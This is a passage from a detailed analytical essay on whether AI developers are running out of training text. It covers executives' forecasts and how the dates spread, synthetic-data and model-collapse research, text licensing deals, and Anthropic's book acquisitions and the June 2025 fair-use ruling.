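By November 2024, Amodei was treating the data shortage as the latest in a line of mistaken objections. In an interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he listed it after the older argument that models could learn syntax but never meaning. Each time, he said, either researchers had found a way around the problem or scaling itself had solved it. He considered a shortage of data "definitely possible" but would bet against it, as he would against most limits. He expected synthetic data, or models that reason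 at length combined with reinforcement learning, to get past it. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic for comment that week, the company pointed to this interview (passage reproduced in Willison 2024), so his answers were close to an official position.

Amodei said that the internet holds hundreds of trillions of words, much of it repetitive or written for search engines. The figure might come from Epoch AI, which had published a count of 510 trillion tokens, about 400 trillion words, five months earlier. But he named no source, and a company that collects web text in bulk can make its own estimate.

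In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei gave "maybe 20 or 25%" as the chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years. That figure was for a stall from any cause, so his estimate for a stall due to data alone must have been lower.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes two blunter statements and cites no study for either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". In January 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, claimed that all human data for AI training had been exhausted. Sutskever's timing agrees with Epoch AI's 2022 forecast for high-quality text, but Epoch AI had replaced that date six months before he spoke. Musk's claim contradicts the newer forecast. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by mid-2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth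 of Epoch AI's effective stock. Epoch AI's figures supported only milder claims, so both men were more likely generalizing from what they had seen inside their own companies, where the text worth training on may well have seemed used up.

OpenMined disagrees with them both, and estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01 percent of all data. But its total for all data includes hospital records, company files and every other kind of private data, whereas Epoch AI counted public text, so the two estimates can both be right. OpenMined also has an interest in the question, because it builds networks that give AI developers access to private data.

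Altman and Amodei played the problem down, but they ran companies that needed investors to believe in ever larger training runs. So their statements are better evidence that they had thought about a shortage than of how serious they believed it to be.

### How the dates spread

Practitioners could read about the forecast almost at once. DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches AI courses online, summarized the 2022 paper in *Will We Have Enough Data?*, apparently published in 2023, and told readers that a shortage of text could cause trouble as early as that year. Its editors ended by saying that innovators have sometimes thanked a naysayer "for drawing attention to an important problem". That would be an example of the direct route, but they offered it as a general observation and named no laboratory that had done so.

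News articles then linked the forecast to the laboratories' behavior. When the Times published its investigation, The Daily Beast's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI Flouted Ethics to Harvest Data* opened with a research firm's estimate that public data might run out by 2026, and said the three companies had acted "faced with the impending shortage". The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* described a "ticking clock" forcing developers to think more creatively, and gave as examples Google's idea of using people's documents and spreadsheets, Meta's interest in Simon & Schuster and Altman's remark of May 2023. Neither article gives evidence that the forecast caused the companies' behavior, though a reader would naturally infer it, and OpenAI's behavior began a year before the forecast existed.

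Comparisons to natural resources spread along with the forecast dates. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" when he spoke to O'Brien. Selena Deckelmann, the chief product and technology officer of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, joked in the same article about not lopping the top off every mountain. "Peak data" adapts the phrase "peak oil". These comparisons mislead in one respect, because training a model on a text does not use the text up.

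Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field that journalists and officials use widely, gave the dates more authority by repeating them. Palazzolo read the forecast in the 2024 edition and concluded that language models might soon hit a "quality wall", though she also saw evidence that the situation was less bad. According to Data Stewards (2026), a site for people who manage data in the public interest, the 2026 edition paired Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 with leading researchers' worries about "peak data". Its editors also judged that synthetic data could not yet fully replace human text in pretraining. The pairing makes it look as if insiders had confirmed the forecast. In a sense they had, since they did not rely on it, but insiders and forecasters had both learned from the same scaling research, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate lines of evidence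 would be.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts write for governments, made a similar point. It names computing power, better algorithms and data as the three drivers of frontier AI, and warns that the limited supply of high-quality language data could constrain future progress. Yao (2026) cited this passage alongside Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The large-model race enters its second half"), an October 2026 article in Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper.

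The forecast lost some accuracy as it spread. Yao writes that good public text will be nearly exhausted in those years "at the current rate of training consumption". But Epoch AI's dates depend on training sets growing, and at their current size the text would never run out. Yao also writes that GPT-4's training text amounted to nearly everything people have learned since writing began. The scaling formula puts that training text at 13 trillion tokens, about 4 percent of the effective stock.

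### China's plan for data

Forecasts are most likely to have affected policy in China. In June 2026, its National Data Administration announced a nationwide plan to build validated training datasets by 2028, Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. Stan also mentions Epoch AI's estimate, describing it as the prospect that good public text could run out worldwide within six years.

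But Chinese officials had a more pressing reason of their own. According to the internet tracker W3Techs, only 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, while nearly half is in English. The Chinese share of Epoch AI's 510 trillion raw tokens would be about 6.6 trillion, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3. The figure is rough because a share of web content is not exactly a share of tokens. It also leaves out the large amount of text on WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share data with other developers. Still, it was apparent without a forecast that a Chinese laboratory that wanted to train mainly on open text in its own language would have run out before 2026.

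The plan addresses a different problem from the one Epoch AI measured. It covers manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots, for which the public web holds little useful material at any date. Its 2028 deadline matches Epoch AI's median year, probably by coincidence. Yu Xiaohui, whom Stan quotes in support of the plan, describes it in terms of competition, which he says now depends on the supply of high-quality data as well as on models and computing power.

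### What the evidence supports

There is little evidence that the forecasts directly influenced the laboratories. In public laboratory papers, court exhibits and company filings, no developer appears to give them as its reason for buying text, generating it or changing how it trains models. Researchers do cite them. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), a paper about training models on the pooled resources of many small devices, cites Epoch AI's 2024 study by Villalobos and colleagues. But someone proposing a new method needs a reference for the problem it solves, and Epoch AI's study is the obvious one, so the citation does not show that the forecast prompted the work.

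The lack of documents is weaker evidence than it would be in a more open industry. Palazzolo noted how little outsiders know about the data behind GPT-4 and Claude 3. A planning memo that quoted Epoch AI would normally stay private, though copyright lawsuits may yet make one public.

There is more evidence that the forecasts influenced laboratories indirectly, but it shows only that they reached journalists, the editors of major reports and Chinese state media. It is much harder to find a case in which one of these people then changed what a laboratory did. OpenAI itself gave publishers a better argument than the forecasts did when it told the House of Lords in December 2023 that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. The New York Times sued the company that same month for using its articles without payment. Data Stewards attributes websites' decisions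 to shut out AI developers largely to resentment at how the developers had already taken data, and OpenMined also cites the load that crawlers put on servers and the loss of visitors.

Investors have put money into companies that sell training data. Yao gives two examples. Snorkel AI's valuation tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion, and Mecka AI, which records human movement for robot makers, raised $60 million. Snorkel AI's revenue grew 18-fold over the same year, which means customers were already buying. Investors who follow such sales are reacting to demand from AI developers and others, so here the developers seem to have influenced the investors.

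The remaining explanation is a common cause, and the evidence that it gave rise to the strategy is strong. OpenAI was looking for text a year before the first forecast. Google's researchers supplied the formula that the forecasters used. Amodei had helped establish the scaling laws and was thinking about reinforcement learning in 2020. Meta is the weakest case, because its search probably came after the forecast, but rivalry with OpenAI is an adequate explanation for it. The common cause was the wider belief that more good data makes better models, together with each company's experience of trying to collect it and, after November 2022, the race that ChatGPT started. The Chinchilla paper was not the only cause, because the shortage in 2021 came before it.

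There is only a moderate case that the forecasts influenced laboratories' decisions after 2023. Laboratories that already knew about the problem could still have moved sooner or spent more because a respected institute had predicted the year it would arrive, and a researcher might have used that prediction to support a budget request. Nobody has documented an example. Any effect would be on the size and timing of the response, which are much harder to trace than its beginning.

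## Synthetic data

In May 2023, Altman responded to the shortage by saying that models would soon be smart enough to write good training data. That year, Microsoft researchers trained small models on lessons written by a larger one. Synthetic data is material like this, produced by a model instead of a person. Developers make it in three main ways: a model rewrites existing web pages, writes new teaching material, or solves problems whose answers a program can check.

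### Rewriting web pages

Rewriting puts human-written text into another form while keeping its content. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues took passages from C4, a public collection of web text, and limited them to 300 tokens because longer passages often lost information when rewritten. They prompted Mistral-7B, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, to paraphrase the passages in Wikipedia-style English, in words a toddler would understand, in terse and abstruse prose, or as questions and answers. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts of originals and rewrites. They kept the originals because rewriting removes typos and bad grammar, which a model has to handle in users' messages.

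Mixing C4 web text with rewrites of it sped up pretraining about threefold. A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and their rewrites averaged 49.4 percent on eight general question-answering tests, while TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, averaged 47.4 percent. A model trained on the same 85 billion tokens of C4 without rewrites also averaged 47.4 percent, and doubling its text did not help. Scores on these tests hardly respond to the amount of web text at this model size, so they cannot show how much human text the rewrites replaced. The results do show that a change of style helps a small model answer questions.

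Maini also worked on *BeyondWeb* (2025), in which DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for other developers, combined several kinds of rewriting. Models trained on 40 percent rewrites and 60 percent RedPajama, a collection of web text, beat models trained on RedPajama alone. At 8 billion parameters, the model with rewrites averaged 63.7 percent on 14 tests, against 56.6 percent for the other, and it needed only 23 billion tokens to match what the other reached after 180 billion. Some of this gain comes from selection, because DatologyAI rewrote only good pages from another collection, while RedPajama is only lightly filtered.

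A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the two effects. A model trained on two passes through 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5 percent. Another, trained on one pass through the same text and one rewritten version of it, scored 49.2 percent. The second model had no additional source material, so rewriting alone accounted for the 3.7-point gain. DatologyAI sells this service, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

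*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares recipes for rewriting web pages as training data. Most of the team works at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each recipe. The baseline was DCLM, the best of the filtered web collections they tried, which scored an average of 13.8 out of 100 across 12 tests. Most of the older rewriting styles did no better. Turning pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, tables, tutorials or lists of common questions raised the score to between 14.3 and 15.3, and the final dataset reached 17.2 in its best format. Any share of synthetic text from 10 to 90 percent helped, and 60 to 80 percent helped most.

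The gains were uneven. Tables raised the score on a reading comprehension test by 18.7 points, but ordinary web text still did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from text that resembles the tests rather than from generally better training data. The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above about a billion parameters, so the rewriter does not need to add much knowledge of its own.

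### Writing new textbooks

This method uses a topic or short prompt to generate a new lesson, story or exercise. Researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and showed that even very small models trained on it wrote coherent English. Microsoft used GPT-3.5 to generate billions of tokens of textbook-like material for its phi models. These models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and, according to *BeyondWeb*, outperformed models up to ten times larger.

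The method is expensive because the generator has to supply all the facts, and only a large model contains enough of them. Developers also choose the topics. Maini and colleagues point out that developers will get good test results if they generate lessons on the subjects those tests cover, and that it is unclear how much of phi's success came from this rather than from well-written text.

Output has been small. Cosmopedia, an open collection made in the same way, holds 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories but only about 27 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of a percent of Epoch AI's effective stock of human text. DatologyAI had to repeat it to fill a training run. The company also found that summarizing web text gave most of the same benefit at lower cost. A model trained on web text and Cosmopedia scored 47.1 percent, and one trained on web text and plain summaries of it scored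 46.7, compared with 45.5 for web text alone. Much of the benefit of a generated textbook apparently comes from condensing information, which a modest model can do with existing pages. Microsoft also turned to rewriting for Phi-4, its 2024 model.

### Solutions that a checker accepts

The third method begins with a problem. A model writes many solutions, and a program runs the code, compares the final answer with a known one or applies the rules of proof. Only solutions that pass go into the training set. Researchers have filtered generated code in this way, and others have used a logic engine to verify solutions to Olympiad geometry problems. (Reinforcement learning uses similar checkers, but turns the verdict into a reward.)

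In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues measured how much an outside checker helps. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 percent of the true value. The model's first answer was correct 20.2 percent of the time. When the model produced 50 candidates and chose the one it rated most probable, accuracy was 19.2 percent. When an outside checker chose the best of the same 50, accuracy was 60.4 percent, so the model often produced correct answers that it failed to pick out.

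The checker does not have to be perfect. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the model gives the wrong one with probability p. The checker keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. The training set then holds right and wrong answers in the proportion (1 − p)φ to pψ, and right answers are in the majority if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that a simple kind of classifier with unlimited training data learns the right rule if most of the answers it trains on are right, and the opposite rule if most are wrong. Without a checker to filter the answers, the model that produces them must therefore be right more than half the time. With a checker that keeps 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, the model can be wrong just under 75 percent of the time. A model that is wrong 70 percent of the time can then produce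 useful training data, because 56 percent of the answers the checker keeps are right.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic samples beat the full human-written set. But most writing has no automatic check like the one a compiler provides for code. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues got worse results when the newer, stronger Llama 3 chose among Llama 2's summaries than when Llama 2 chose among them itself.

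### Where new information comes from

A model's output contains no information about the world beyond what was in its training text and its prompt. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a record can lose information about the thing recorded but cannot add any. If the training text does not give the population of a village, a model can still generate a million pages that state one, but a reader could not tell from those pages which figures, if any, are correct.

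Information that the model lacks has to come from outside it. When a model rewrites a page, the source page supplies that information. When a model generates solutions that are then checked, the check supplies it, but only a little per solution. Accepting or rejecting a solution provides at most one bit, and choosing the best of 50 provides at most 5.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50. But those bits concern correctness, which the model could not judge. People also add information when they choose topics, write prompts and decide which pages to rewrite.

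Synthetic text can help train a model even if it adds no new information. A model learns only part of what its pretraining text contains, so a clearer or shorter version of a known fact may teach it more than the original. Synthetic text can also pass information from a model trained on a lot of text to one trained on little, which makes most of the published experiments harder to interpret.

*BeyondWeb* describes an experiment in which DatologyAI limited a model to 10 billion tokens of human text. The model scored 45.5 percent after training on that text twice, and 46.2 percent when DatologyAI added either 10 billion tokens of machine-written continuations or 10 billion tokens of new human text. The synthetic text seems to have fully substituted for new human text here. However, DatologyAI acknowledges that Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the continuations, had trained on trillions of tokens and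 may have passed on knowledge from human text that the smaller model was not supposed to have. A laboratory that has already trained on nearly all public text has no model with broader training to generate its synthetic data.

### Model collapse

Training successive models on the output of earlier ones can damage them, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Take the heights of 100 adults, with a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 cm. Fit a normal distribution by computing the sample's mean and the average squared distance from it. Then discard the real heights, draw 100 artificial ones from the fitted curve, fit again and repeat. The average squared distance comes out a little too small every time, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n samples,

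expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

and after k rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k of the original.

| Rounds | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

The tails of the distribution disappear first. In the original population, about one adult in 740 is taller than 2 metres. On a curve with the same mean and 37 percent of the variance, the proportion is about one in 2.8 million, so a sample of 100 will almost never include such a person. The mean also drifts, typically by about 8 cm over the 100 rounds.

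Statisticians usually correct the shortfall in variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Nearly every individual chain of refits still shrinks towards zero, while a few chains with very large variance hold up the average. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally showed that even with this correction the standard deviation falls to almost nothing after roughly n rounds. By their formula for one simple model of text, a word that occurs once in the original has about an 84 percent chance of vanishing within ten rounds, but a word that occurs 100 times almost certainly survives. Since language models train on trillions of tokens, common words would take a very long time to disappear, but rare names and facts are at much greater risk.

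*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to wide attention in *Nature*. The team continued training OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset instead of the real one, and repeated the process. Performance fell, and the output became stranger. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

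Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody throws the old data away. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories and had each one write a new dataset of the same size. In one series the new dataset replaced the previous one, and the error on held-out stories rose with each round. In the other they added it to everything that came before, and the error stayed level or fell. Replacement did damage even when they enlarged the synthetic dataset each round to match the growing one, though more slowly. (Their "real" data was itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether keeping the original set matters, and says little about human writing as such.)

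They also proved a version for linear regression, where the model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Relative to the first model's error, the error after n rounds is

replacing: n

adding: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds of fitting a linear regression to its own synthetic output, the squared error is 10 times the original if each new batch replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original.

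Even when a model's error stays bounded, it still rises. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models that kept accumulating synthetic data ended up worse than a model trained on the real data alone. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their own experiment with pictures of faces, adding synthetic images to the real ones instead of replacing them slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

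The disagreement is partly over the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on collapse and found eight definitions, from any rise in error to an error that grows without limit. They interpret Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment as showing that the error rose at first and then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which counts as collapse under only some of the definitions. They consider it unrealistic that synthetic data would replace all the original data, but see the loss of rare material as a real danger. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the earlier reply, so the two papers are not independent, but Shumailov and colleagues' result with 10 percent of the original text supports the same conclusion.

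Rewriting as developers practise it differs from the setups both sides used in the collapse experiments, because each rewrite starts from a human page and the originals stay in the mixture. A milder form of the problem does occur. When Niklaus and colleagues asked several models for mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 opened with the same word. SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68 percent of its outputs had complete solutions, but its more varied text trained a better model.

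### How much synthetic text developers use

The best-documented figures are for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that the American company Arcee AI released for anyone to download. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), it trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of them went into the mixture, about 40 percent of it was synthetic. The remaining 12 trillion tokens are only about 4 percent of the effective stock of public text, so Arcee turned to synthetic text long before that stock could have run out. The report credits the data preparation as a whole for the model's results and gives no separate gain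 for the synthetic tokens.

Nvidia has published its Nemotron-CC collection, which includes about 2 trillion rewritten tokens, so others can test it. In DatologyAI's tests at 8 billion parameters, a mixture made up of 40 percent the best of these tokens scored 4.5 points above plain RedPajama. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, the same part of the collection scored 13.5, slightly below DCLM's 13.8. Nvidia's rewrites were therefore clearly better than unselected web text but no better than well-filtered web text. Any claimed gain from synthetic data depends heavily on which kind of web text it is compared with.

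For other models, the evidence is mostly developers' own statements. *BeyondWeb* lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5 among models whose developers report substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it, without giving shares. Niklaus and colleagues mention several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. In a training set as large as Llama 3's, 500 billion tokens would be about 3 percent. The range between that and Trinity's 40 percent is too wide to say what share is typical.

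Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, consider it obvious that closed laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they did not investigate whether it can enlarge a training corpus without making the model worse. Outsiders don't know what share of a frontier model's pretraining text is synthetic, which model wrote it, or how much the loss would rise without it, so they can't tell whether it contributed to the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

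### Does it stretch the stock?

Most of the experiments measure test scores after a fixed amount of training, so their results are about compute. Because the forecasts are about the supply of text, a more useful measure would be how much additional human text a developer would need to get the same improvement.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much human text synthetic text could replace. They gave a 300-million-parameter model 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as it could use. With the best number of repeated passes over the text, its loss on unseen web pages was 3.55. Mixing in 32 rewrites of every page lowered the loss to 3.41, and more rewrites would probably have helped little. Without rewrites, the model would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to reach 3.41. The rewrites, about 3.7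 billion tokens, therefore lowered the loss as much as 96 million more human tokens would have, a ratio of nearly 40 to one. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting generated reasoning between them worked better, matching the loss expected from 1.80 times as much human text.

Those factors would delay the exhaustion date in Epoch AI's forecast by only a few months. With training sets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a stock 1.48 times as large lasts about five months longer, and one 1.80 times as large about eight. A frontier laboratory may gain even less, because the rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on far more text than the model under test. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to hold for a model that rewrites its own training text, given enough compute and data, but they did not have the budget to train one.

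Rewriting low-quality pages could add more text. Epoch AI's quality filter keeps only 12 to 29 percent of the text on the indexed web. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages that a classifier had rated lowest for educational value and mixed them with an equal amount of good text. A model trained on the mixture scored 13.0, against 11.8 for good text alone. If rewriting made every discarded page usable, the amount of distinct text would grow three- to ninefold, which would delay exhaustion by about one and a half to two and a half years. This is an upper limit, because many of those pages contain little worth rewriting. Compute would not be much of an obstacle. Niklaus and colleagues generated 33 million tokens per hour on each graphics processor, and at that speed 10,000 processors could write 300 trillion tokens in about 38 days.

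It is less clear whether the gains carry over to very large models. Patel and Han suggest that data quality might matter less for them, because a small model uses up its limited capacity on bad text, whereas a large one may be able to absorb almost everything and sort out the useful part. If so, a frontier model would lose much of the benefit that a 1-billion-parameter model gets from rewriting. The published results show no such decline so far. DatologyAI's advantage over plain web text was 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion and 7.1 at 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points at four sizes from 0.5 to 6.2 billion. But the largest of these models is small by current standards, and Trinity Large, the one well-documented big model, has no version without synthetic text to compare it with.

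In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model averaged 43.6 percent on nine tests when it had only a twentieth of its compute-optimal amount of human text, repeated until further passes stopped helping. With all the fresh text it could use, it averaged 48.4 percent. The experiments with rewriting suggest that synthetic text can close part of such a gap, and that the better a laboratory already filters and repeats its text, the smaller that part is.

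Unlike other synthetic data, checked solutions have a supply that doesn't depend on the stock of human writing. A laboratory can create new mathematics and programming problems for as long as it has compute, and each check adds information the model did not have. But checked solutions cover a narrow range of subjects, and a model cannot learn from them what happened last year or what a particular person wrote. For that, a laboratory still needs human text, and much of the text it has not yet used belongs to someone else.

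## Buying text

Since 2023, AI developers have paid news publishers, the discussion site Reddit and at least one book publisher to use their text. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books to scan, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had earlier downloaded from pirate sites. All this text amounts to roughly half a percent of the effective stock, far too little to delay exhaustion noticeably, so the developers must have had other reasons to pay.

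### What a licence buys

A licence is an owner's permission to use a text in ways that copyright or a website's terms might otherwise forbid. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes a typical one. News Corp, whose newspapers include The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, gave OpenAI access to their current articles and archives, and permission to display the text in answers to users' questions. OpenAI may also use the material to "enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to cover training. The deal did not cover News Corp's other businesses, which include the book publisher HarperCollins.

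Only a publisher's archive adds much to pretraining. Fresh articles mostly serve retrieval, in which software looks up current pages and gives them to a trained model along with the user's question. The model's parameters do not change, and a few articles are enough for each answer. Publishers want money for this because a reader who gets a summary from a chatbot often doesn't visit their site. A licence also gives the laboratory legal cover, since the publisher can hardly sue over uses it has agreed to.

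Buyers seem to want training rights less than they used to. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026 and finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Some sellers are also withholding training rights. Princeton University Press, for example, let AI research tools retrieve selected books but did not permit training on them, according to Lorica's *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026).

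If laboratories were buying text to delay running out of it, training rights should be gaining value as 2028 approaches. But in June 2025 a US judge ruled that training on books needs no licence, which gave buyers another reason to stop paying for those rights.

### The main deals

OpenAI signed most of the early deals. In July 2023 it licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive. That December it reached an agreement with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, that covered both training and summaries in ChatGPT. When Reddit filed to sell shares in 2024, it disclosed that it had signed data licences that January worth $203 million over two to three years. Google was one of the buyers, paying about $60 million a year according to press reports.

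| Date | Seller and buyer | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press and OpenAI | undisclosed |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | tens of millions of euros, in press reports |
| January 2024 | Reddit with Google and others | $203 million over two to three years, in Reddit's filing |
| May 2024 | Reddit and OpenAI | undisclosed |
| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years, in The Wall Street Journal |
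| November 2024 | HarperCollins and a technology company | $5,000 a book |
| May 2025 | The New York Times and Amazon | $20 to 25 million a year, in press reports |
| November 2026 (date of report) | Mediahuis and Google | €40 million, in a press report |

The buyer in the HarperCollins deal is widely believed to be Microsoft, according to Publishers Weekly. Authors split the fee with the publisher. The sum for Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, comes from a report of a secret agreement listed in *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026), from a newsletter on the news business.

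More deals followed in November 2026. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta signed a multi-year licence with the magazine publisher. Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects the change to election night, which suggests that Anthropic wanted current news more than an archive.

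None of these sellers has much text by the standards of pretraining. Reddit reported about 17 billion posts and comments in its filing. At 30 words each, they would make about 640 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the effective stock, and crawlers could already reach much of that. A news archive of ten million articles at 800 words each would be 10 billion tokens, or about 0.003 percent of the stock. If News Corp's archive were that size, OpenAI would be paying about $25,000 per million tokens. That price makes sense only if the articles are worth far more than ordinary web text or if OpenAI was mainly paying for something else.

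### Anthropic's library

The best evidence of why a laboratory wants particular text comes from a lawsuit against Anthropic. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in August 2024 over its use of their books. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what the company had done.

Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but chose to pirate them to avoid what Dario Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021, the co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. The first two downloads came before any published exhaustion date,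 so the forecasts cannot explain why Anthropic started collecting books.

According to the order, Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, and it came to value "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". It could have trained without any books, but it would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and energy for extra training. Books were therefore a cheap substitute for other spending, including spending on the kind of expert-written material that laboratories now buy in quantity.

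Anthropic gradually became less willing to train on pirated copies "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers that spring about licences, then let the conversations lapse and began buying printed books in bulk. The company called this Project Panama. According to a Washington Post report on court files that a judge unsealed in January 2026, Anthropic had considered buying from libraries or from shops such as the Strand in New York (excerpted by infoDOCKET, 2026). It bought mostly from large second-hand dealers, including Better World Books and World of Books, often in batches of tens of thousands (same report, reproduced by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society).

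Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"). That works out at between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars a book. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. A proposal to vendors called for scanning between 500,000 and two million books in six months, Literary Hub reports.

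### The ruling of June 2025

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. Alsup applied this test separately to each kind of copy Anthropic had made and reached different results.

Alsup found that copying books to train a model was fair use. Training turned the books into something quite different, and the authors did not allege that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had ever shown users infringing copies of their work. They argued that models would flood the market with competing books. He answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing authors.

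Scanning the purchased books was fair for the narrower reason that Anthropic destroyed each printed copy it owned and kept one digital file in its place, which kept the number of copies from rising. A company that kept the originals might have a weaker case, so destroying them is legally safer.

Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated copies. The company had kept them in a permanent general library, including copies of books it had decided never to train on. He held that buying a book later did not excuse having stolen it.

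The part of the ruling that matters most for the price of text is Alsup's holding that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in training licences. The authors had argued that free training would destroy this new market, and Alsup assumed that it could develop. If he is right, a developer in the United States can get a book for training for the price of a second-hand copy plus the scanning, and the author receives nothing. Willison (2025) predicted that bulk retailers of used books would do well.

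But Alsup is only one trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree with his decision. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case the same month because the authors had not shown that Meta's models could harm their sales, so better-prepared authors could still win. Dozens of other suits were still open in mid-2026. In July, the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google for training its Gemini models on books, TMTPost reports. They complain partly that publishers had let Google use the books only for limited purposes such as its book search.

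### A settlement that bought no text

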